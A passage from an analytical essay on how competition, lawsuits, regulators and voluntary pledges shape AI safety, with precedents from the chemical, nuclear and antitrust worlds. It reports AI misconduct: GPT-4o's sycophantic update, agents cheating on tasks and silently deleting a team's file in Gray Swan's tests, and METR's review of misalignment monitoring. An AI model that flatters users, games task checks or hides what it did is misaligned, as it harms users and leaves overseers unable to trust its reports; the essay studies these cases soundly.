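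Developers' models also differ most in the qualities that buyers can least easily see, according to Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They scored ten models on 48,540 simulated conversations. The gap between the best and worst model was 15.9 percentage points for helpful behaviour and 38.6 points for avoiding harmful behaviour. The models were weakest at supporting users' own learning, where they avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 16.3% of evaluations. One would expect this pattern if competition had made the models more alike in visible quality but had not affected the rest. But the two scores come from different tests, so part of the difference between the gaps may reflect how hard each test is. Another AI model marked the conversations, and it agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they checked.

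### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in under a year. For each update, engineers take a model that has learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

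This time OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

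The tests before release gave conflicting results. Automated evaluations looked good. In an A/B test, where some users get the new version and others keep the old one, people seemed to like the update. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before launch said the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts mostly to track progress.

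OpenAI's testers were uneasy about the model but its users approved of it, and the company went with the users. The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured users' ratings, preferences and usage, and the new reward signal had trained the model to win the same kind of ratings.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was not working as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a very large number of people were exposed to the fault in only a few days.

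OpenAI published two statements about the launch, though no law required it to. In the second, it said the launch was "the wrong call" and promised that problems with personality, reliability or deception could block a release even when A/B test results were good. It also promised sycophancy tests, an early trial for volunteers, and notice of changes it considered minor. It had not announced this change in advance because it expected users to find it subtle. The software developer Willison (2025) had found the first statement "relatively thin", but welcomed the second and compared it to a good report on a system outage.

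Competitors are not blamed in either statement, and a monopolist could also have trained its model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times found evidence of commercial pressure. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), they reported that people who tried the April update were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. In October 2025, after OpenAI had moved to a safer model, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version was not connecting with users. The goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

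Users also pushed in the same direction. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people missed the older model's warmth that the company restored that model for paying subscribers within days. The April fault was easy to spot because the flattery was absurd and people shared examples online. A slightly too agreeable model might have passed every test and kept its users happy.

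### Lawsuits over minors and chatbots

The best-known case concerns Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that it had designed the app to create dependence and had failed to protect children. She also sued Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology.

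In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead, including the claim that the app was a defective product. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. At this stage a court assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. The ruling made it easier for other families to sue, but it did not establish what caused the boy's death.

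Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Jordan Mills, 2026) counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases. Because the cases settled, no jury decided whether the product was defective or had caused a death. In November 2025, Character.AI had already stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended chats with its characters because of pressure from lawsuits and regulators, not because customers were leaving for something safer.

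The case most clearly linked to competition is against OpenAI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025, and his parents sued in August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in them and gave him information about methods. They also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to launch the model before Google announced a new Gemini. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. He died two weeks before the sycophantic update, so it cannot have contributed. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed that November, four of them over deaths.

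It will be hard to prove that a chatbot did or did not cause a user's suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. That is about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. With so many people in distress talking to chatbots, some would have died whatever the chatbot wrote, but a small change in how it responds could affect thousands. A court can examine one person's conversations in detail, but to find out whether one model is more dangerous than another, researchers would need records that only the developers have.

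Liability also depends on the company being able to pay damages, and Character.AI may no longer be able to. Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, describes the company's bankruptcy filing and a $10 million offer for a package that includes the app and its users' chat histories. The deal as described would transfer those records without asking users again. Few teenagers would have thought to compare chatbots by what happens to their messages if the company fails.

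### What regulators did, and when

On 11 September 2025 (DLA Piper, *AI companion bots*, 2025), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that children use as companions. It asked how they make money from user engagement, approve characters, and measure harm before and after release. The FTC used its power to conduct studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose. Such a study can reveal hidden information, but it does not require anyone to change a product.

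The agency went further a year later, confirming on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). Two weeks later it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as Curi (2026) first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* and a spokesperson confirmed to CBS News. Each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which attributes these details to Axios's unnamed source. Such subpoenas collect evidence for possible litigation and are not a finding that either company broke the law.

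The law behind the subpoenas is well suited to products whose quality buyers can't see. It lets the FTC act against deceptive claims about safety. It also lets the FTC act against a practice as unfair if the practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Hidden dangers can fit this test because they are hard for consumers to avoid.

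The FTC can push this only so far. In 1978 it proposed restricting television advertisements for sugary foods aimed at children. The Washington Post's editorial board mocked the agency as a "national nanny", and Congress cut back its powers. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares that episode with the agency's recent activity on AI.

New York and California passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. New York requires operators to refer users who show signs of suicidal thinking to crisis services, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243 imposes similar duties and adds protections for children, including a reminder every three hours to take a break and measures against sexually explicit content. It also lets injured people sue, so families do not have to wait for an official to act. Connecticut has since passed its own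 law, SB 5.

| Event | Response | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer's death, February 2024 | Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | 8 months |
| | FTC's orders to seven companies, September 2025 | 18 months |
| | New York's law in force, November 2025 | 20 months |
| | California's law in force, January 2026 | 22 months |
| News of the attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | FTC subpoenas, October 2026 | 3 months |

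The public learned of the death mainly through the lawsuit, so it is fairer to measure regulators' response time from October 2024. By that measure, New York took about a year and California about 14 months, which is quick for legislation. Italy's privacy authority acted even sooner, using data protection law. In February 2023 it ordered the companion app Replika to stop using Italians' data, partly because the app did not check users' ages, and it later fined the app's maker €5 million.

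Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that legislators are now moving too fast. State legislators have introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety, many of which copy age checks, content restrictions and bans from social media policy. Ambrose, who works at a think tank that takes funding from technology companies, considers those measures ineffective and prefers transparency, parental controls and narrow safeguards. But parents cannot easily judge whether parental controls work. Brinsa describes a test of ChatGPT in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but a parent who received no alert would have no reason to suspect that the system had failed.

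### Social media as a precedent

Social media companies also competed for young people's attention while holding evidence about harm to which their users had no access. In March 2020, researchers at Facebook, which owned Instagram and is now Meta, told colleagues that 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The public learned of the finding in September 2021, when The Wall Street Journal published it using documents from former employee Frances Haugen. Facebook replied that on most of the other problems it had asked about, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt. A survey of this kind cannot settle whether the app caused the distress, but it gave the company enough reason to investigate further.

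The law responded slowly. Most US states sued Meta in October 2023. Britain passed its Online Safety Act the same month, but the act's main duties to protect children applied only from July 2025. Australia barred under-16s from major platforms in December 2025. The US Senate passed a children's online safety bill by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the bill lapsed because the House did not take it up.

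In March 2026, when Instagram was more than 15 years old, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about how safe its platforms were for children. The jury imposed $375 million in penalties, equal to about 16 hours of Meta's 2025 revenue. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their products and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had started using them as a child. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. Meta and YouTube said they would appeal.

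Families suing chatbot companies have one legal advantage over the plaintiffs in the social media trials. Section 230, a US law from 1996, protects platforms from most liability for what their users post, so those plaintiffs had to target the products' design instead. The law is much less likely to protect chatbot companies, because a chatbot's words come from the company's own model.

How a company earns its money may affect users more than how many rivals it has. A platform paid by advertisers earns more when people stay longer. A chatbot company that charges a flat monthly fee earns the same however long a customer talks, and heavy users cost more to serve. It still has some reason to make customers attached, because it wants them to renew. As more of ChatGPT's income comes from advertisements, OpenAI will have more of the incentive social media companies had to keep people using the product.

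### When rivalry protects users

Competition lets dissatisfied users switch to another chatbot. OpenAI's reversal in April 2025 took days, whereas the fastest state law took a year, and a company whose customers could not leave would have had less reason to hurry. Business customers are especially well placed to punish a company for a bad model because they can test it on their own work, count its errors and switch suppliers. Switching is harder for a teenager attached to a particular character, because it means losing the companion, and the users most affected may be the least willing to leave.

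Published comparisons could help by showing users differences in quality that they can't easily see for themselves. The usual example is Los Angeles County, where restaurants began displaying hygiene grades in 1998. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that hygiene scores rose and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalysed the data in 2019 and attributed the fall in illness to an earlier salmonella outbreak in the region, which had made illness unusually common in the years before grading. Inspectors' scores may therefore have improved without the food becoming safer, and AI rankings could have the same problem.

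On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public ranking of AI models' behaviour. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, cheat to get a task marked as done. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

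| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the ranking mean little. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1%, but its plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%. The large differences are real and matter outside the laboratory. *Your AIs don't do what you want* describes a collection of more than 3,000 cases of such cheating in actual use, some of which cost thousands of dollars.

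The results partly fit the hopeful view of competition. OpenAI and Anthropic sell heavily to businesses, which notice when an agent deletes their files, and their models took the first seven places. Anthropic cut its rate from 14.1% with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5 before the tracker existed. But xAI and Google also sell to businesses, and Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so market pressure has not been enough to keep the rate low for every model.

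The tracker is too new to show whether customers reward a good score. GPT-6.2 Astra's debut is a discouraging sign, because early testers disliked using the release that includes the model that cheats least. Buyers also need to know which score matters to them. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent reads.

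Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. It pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to the developers it ranks. A company that depended on those sales might hesitate to publish an embarrassing result, although judging by the figures for Google and xAI, Gray Swan seems not to have withheld such results so far.

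The tracker also covers some hidden harms to ordinary users. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on sycophancy and 30.7% on dark patterns, designs that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. Short test conversations cannot measure how months of flattery affect someone. A company's purchasing department may study these scores before signing a contract, but a 14-year-old looking for a chatbot companion almost certainly won't. Saeri and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they surveyed experts, who judged users and the public most vulnerable to AI's risks but gave developers and governments the main responsibility for reducing them.

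## Companies' own safety rules and voluntary pledges

Companies can write rules for themselves much faster than legislatures can. Self-regulation means rules that firms write and enforce themselves, alone or together. The simplest form is one company's policy, which that company can rewrite, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its commitment to pause. In a joint pledge, rivals publicly make the same promises, so outsiders can compare them, but each company still judges whether it has kept its word. An industry club that inspects its members goes further, because outsiders examine each company's work and the club can put pressure on a member that falls short. AI developers have many policies and pledges but no inspecting club.

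A law can make a company's own safety policy partly binding. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The developer can still weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

### The White House accord

The most prominent joint pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four "layers of controls and audits":

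1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The monitoring covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not hack into or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
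3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and make sure that the company acts on them.

The accord covers training as well as release, so it could apply to models that do damage before any customer has used them, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards, and accepted that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

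The accord contained no dates. The deadlines set in December require each company to hire an auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls by the end of the year. The control standards due in January are internal, and Stan reports that the companies only "aim" to hold a first board committee meeting by the end of that month. There is no deadline for finishing an audit. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are supposed to monitor.

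The accord states no penalty for a company that misses a deadline, and the federal task force that runs it has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Companies are supposed to fix the problems their auditors find, but they do not have to delay a release until the problems are fixed, publish the findings or report them to the government. The accord also does not limit how fast a company may develop or release models, so racing firms in Gan's model would continue at full speed under it.

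Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who had called for slower development two weeks earlier, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

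Avani Desai, who runs the security assessment firm Schellman, supports outside audits but objects that the accord does not define who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an auditor that accepts a narrow assignment, or assesses controls that it helped to design, and then issues a favourable report. Without those definitions, two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would probably gain from a rule that favoured accredited auditors, but the danger she describes is real. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001.

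Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that the law should require government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft sells other developers' models as well as its own, so it has less to lose from such a rule than a company that depends on releasing frontier models.

### What became of the 2023 commitments

Before the accord, in July 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine more companies, including Nvidia and Apple, had joined by July 2024. The companies promised to test models internally and externally before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model parameters from theft, reward outsiders who found flaws, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. They also promised to publish each major model's abilities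 and limits, study AI's risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the disclosed conduct of all 16 participating companies against the eight promises. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model parameters, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

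A zero in that study means only that a company published no evidence. Some companies may have protected their models well and kept the details secret from thieves. But users have little reason to rely on a promise that outsiders cannot check, and the companies had written this one themselves. Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories about their progress after a year. She found more testing and better labelling of AI content but little change in transparency or accountability.

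The accord has stricter rules than the 2023 commitments for how a company supervises itself. The earlier pledge did not call for a board committee or an auditor to check the company's controls. However, it committed companies to publishing information about each major model, while reports under the accord go to the directors. A study like Wang and colleagues' would therefore have less public information to use under the accord.

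### The Frontier Model Forum

Five days after the first 2023 commitments, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry group. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum brings together the companies' safety staff, publishes technical papers on subjects such as testing for biological risks, and gives members a channel for sharing information about threats. The founders and charitable foundations also set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research.

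The forum does not inspect, rate or fine its members. Its members fund it, and a company that disliked its advice could ignore it or leave. Faisal reports that the White House task force and the accord's signatories will now communicate through the forum. This gives it a role in carrying out the accord, though neither Nvidia nor xAI was a member when it expanded in 2024. If the signatories wanted a club that inspects its members, they could build one faster from the forum than from scratch, because the forum's members already discuss safety methods there.

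### Evaluators inside the company

Earlier in September, Amodei had proposed a closer check than an annual audit. Frontier developers would give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, so that they could watch safety work as it happened. Evaluators could then see tests that the company abandoned halfway, or hear engineers' doubts that the final report left out.

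Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that Anthropic said it was committing to this without waiting for others, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow. These were still promises in mid-September, and the accord's deadlines do not make them binding. A company can meet every deadline by hiring an auditor who works from documents.

Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Huamani and Chan that the outside checks would remain "company-controlled" until the companies had settled and published their terms. A company can discourage unfavorable findings by choosing its evaluators, limiting what they see or canceling their badges. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, feared that a few powerful American companies would write the standards for everyone. Cohere competes with those companies, but the standards would also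 affect its customers.

Evaluators who work at a company for a long time may come to defer to it. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed examiners inside the largest banks, and after the 2008 financial crisis it asked the finance professor David Beim to find out why they had missed so much. His 2009 report described supervisors who deferred to the banks. Those examiners were public officials with legal powers, and the banks did not choose them. AI evaluators who work at a company's invitation would find it harder to stand up to the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also keeps inspectors permanently at power plants, but it limits how long each may stay at one plant. AI companies could copy that rule at little cost.

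### METR's review of Anthropic

In October 2026, METR, the nonprofit that tested OpenAI's o3, carried out an invited review of part of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had concluded in the report that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examines the reasoning behind that conclusion.

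METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. That is less reassuring, because this reason weakens as models become more capable. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

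The reviewers were willing to criticise Anthropic, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR has said that it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing power. It therefore has more freedom than an auditor who depends on developers' fees, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to carry out another review.

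METR could not establish that the models were safe. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, and a reviewer who works largely from a company's evidence is likely to miss what the company missed. Readers cannot check the withheld examples. METR also could not order better monitoring. A company that receives such a review can improve, dispute it or do nothing, and only its directors, its customers or a government can make it improve.

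### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Chemical companies feared that the public would turn against all of them, and in 1988 their American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to accept codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and transporting chemicals. Through the 1990s they graded their own progress. The association had no explicit penalties for poor results and did not require outside certification until the mid-2000s.

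Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data on 3,606 American facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the toxic releases each facility reported to the government by how harmful the chemicals were, then compared the total with the amount expected for a facility of that size and type. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After joining, members improved more slowly than firms outside the programme.

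The comparison is open to doubt because firms chose whether to join. A company might have joined because it expected its pollution to become harder to control, in which case the programme would not have caused its slow progress. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), a study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They predicted whether each plant would be in the programme from the earlier characteristics of the same firm's other plants. Those characteristics affect the firm's decision to join but should have little direct effect on the plant's own later pollution.

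Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals more than three years of the usual decline. One explanation is that membership gave firms a good reputation whether or not they improved, which reduced the pressure on them to do so.

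In a companion paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), however, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that Responsible Care cut the number of accidents at members' plants by nearly 70%. An explosion damages the company's own equipment and injures its workers, whereas air pollution mostly affects other people, so the programme seems to have helped firms do what was already in their interest. If AI pledges work in the same way, they will do more to stop an agent from deleting a customer's files than to reduce risks to people who never bought the product.

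### Peer inspection in nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the American companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its name from the companies' belief that one more serious accident, at any plant, could close the whole industry.

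Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants. The team spends about two weeks watching operators work, reading maintenance records and comparing what it finds with detailed standards. INPO then grades the plant. Once a year it gathers the companies' chief executives and tells them every plant's grade, so an executive with a poor grade has to face colleagues who know that his plant endangers theirs.

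The industry's mutual insurer also requires plant owners to belong to INPO and considers their grades when setting premiums. A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, makes every reactor owner contribute to the compensation if the damage from an accident anywhere in the country exceeds the plant's own insurance. Owners therefore have a financial reason to care how other owners run their reactors.

Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to change much. In March 1987 the NRC, which licenses the plants, shut Peach Bottom down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment of its management, and the two top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO depended on the NRC, since companies listened to their peers partly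 because the regulator could close a plant.

Plants ran more reliably after INPO began, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO does not deserve all the credit, because the NRC tightened its own rules at the same time. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. Both INPO and the NRC had missed the damage for years. The public also sees little of INPO's work. A campaign group sued for INPO's reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them confidential. Secrecy probably makes plant staff more candid with inspectors, but people living near a plant cannot check the grade INPO gives it.

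### Measuring the accord against the two industries

A company has a financial reason to keep a promise when breaking it would cost more than it saves. Suppose that Alder, the invented chatbot maker, could save $10 million by skipping tests it has promised to run. If an inspector has a 50% chance of finding out, Alder must stand to lose the equivalent of more than $20 million if caught. If the chance is 5%, the figure rises to more than $200 million. Under Responsible Care in the 1990s, companies that broke their promises had almost no chance of being caught and faced no explicit penalty. INPO had trained inspectors, and a company with a bad grade could lose money, its chief executive's standing and eventually its licence to operate.

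How strong those checks need to be also depends on whether a company would suffer from its rivals' accidents, which gives it a reason to want the rules to work, and whether it can win customers by breaking the rules, which makes it more tempted to do so.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders inspect against a common standard | No, members graded themselves | Yes, about every two years | Each company picks its auditor and sets its own minimum standards |
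| Peers learn who is failing | Little pressure on individual firms | Yes, every chief executive hears the grades | No, reports go to the company's own directors |
| Failure costs money | No explicit penalty | Yes, through insurance | No stated penalty |
| A regulator stands behind the scheme | Pollution laws applied, but did not enforce the codes | Yes, the NRC can close a plant | The task force has no legal powers |
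| One firm's accident hurts the others | Partly | Yes, and federal law makes them share the cost | For a catastrophe, but not for most harm to users |
| Members compete for customers | Yes | Very little in INPO's early decades | Yes, intensely |

The accord improves on Responsible Care by bringing in an outside auditor, but in most other ways it is closer to that programme than to INPO. Its signatories range from OpenAI, whose newest model cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, to xAI, whose Grok 4.7 cheated in about half its runs. All of them can tell customers they have signed the same document, so a weak performer may gain the most from it, as the dirtier chemical firms could from Responsible Care.

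The companies could correct some of this themselves by giving their auditors one standard and showing the results to all six chief executives. According to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, the White House may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Insurance would be harder to copy, since Anthropic has warned that catastrophic liabilities could exceed its cover, and an insurer has little influence over risks it does not insure. Washington can already inspire some of the fear that the NRC did. It cut off foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models in June, but it has not tied such action to auditors' findings.

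Competition would remain the largest difference between INPO and an AI version of it. When INPO began, most American power companies were regional monopolies with regulated prices. A plant manager in Ohio could show visitors from a Georgia power company everything that was wrong with his reactor, because they could not take his customers. If OpenAI's engineers inspected Anthropic in the same way, they would see its unreleased models and know which of its products to compete against. An AI version of INPO would therefore need permanent inspectors with no ties to any developer, instead of staff borrowed from rivals.

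## Agreements between rival firms and antitrust law

The power companies that founded INPO could inspect one another's reactors because they hardly competed for customers. AI developers compete hard, so an agreement between them to slow down would also be an agreement to compete less. Antitrust law, which most countries call competition law, exists to stop such agreements. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act has outlawed agreements "in restraint of trade" since 1890. An antitrust exemption lets competitors make agreements that the law might otherwise forbid.

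A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to produce less or charge more. A pact to slow down gives firms much the same incentives. In the earlier example, Alder and Birch would each gain $15 million from an enforceable agreement to test their chatbots fully. Like two oil companies that agree to pump less, both firms gain from the agreement, but either would gain more by secretly breaking it.

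Oil buyers just pay more, while Alder's and Birch's customers might be glad to wait for a safer chatbot. A judge cannot tell the two cases apart by looking at the companies' profits. Gan's estimate of the best delay would not help either, because it leaves out what customers lose by waiting, which is antitrust law's main concern.

### What a court would ask

Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without asking whether they did harm or had a good purpose. Executives can go to prison for making them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), large oil companies had bought up surplus petrol to stop it from lowering prices. They argued that they were only ending ruinous competition, but the Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right.

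Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which has three steps. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. The firms can then show that the agreement also helps competition, for instance by letting them offer a product that none could offer alone. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit. These cases can take years, and defendants usually win.

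It is unclear whether a court would treat a pact on the speed of AI development as illegal *per se*. Plaintiffs would call the pact a limit on output. The firms would reply that courts reserve *per se* treatment for familiar kinds of agreement, and that this one is new.

The closest precedents come from the car industry. In 1969 the largest American carmakers settled a government case that accused them of agreeing to hold back pollution-control devices, partly by installing them only on agreed dates. They admitted nothing but promised to stop. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. An AI pact would differ in delaying the technology that needs safeguards rather than a safeguard itself, but the legal complaint would be similar because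 rivals would still have agreed how fast to improve their products.

AI firms would answer that their pact protects the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had selected an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do inferior work and endanger the public. The Court held that firms cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Because so many products can hurt people, the Court thought that exempting them all would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

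The decision leaves some room for safety agreements, because firms may still argue that an agreement improves competition. If developers agreed to test their models in the same way and publish the scores, customers could compare dangers that they cannot see for themselves. An agreement to hold back better models would not improve competition. Its main benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe, would go largely to people who are not the firms' customers, and a court following *Professional Engineers* would probably refuse to weigh that benefit against the loss of competition.

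### From a petition to a lawsuit

In a June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause in AI development. Soon afterwards, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent such a pause.

On 28 July employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", the petition for an international system to slow AI. They asked the US government to support work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison later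 counted 1,324 names.

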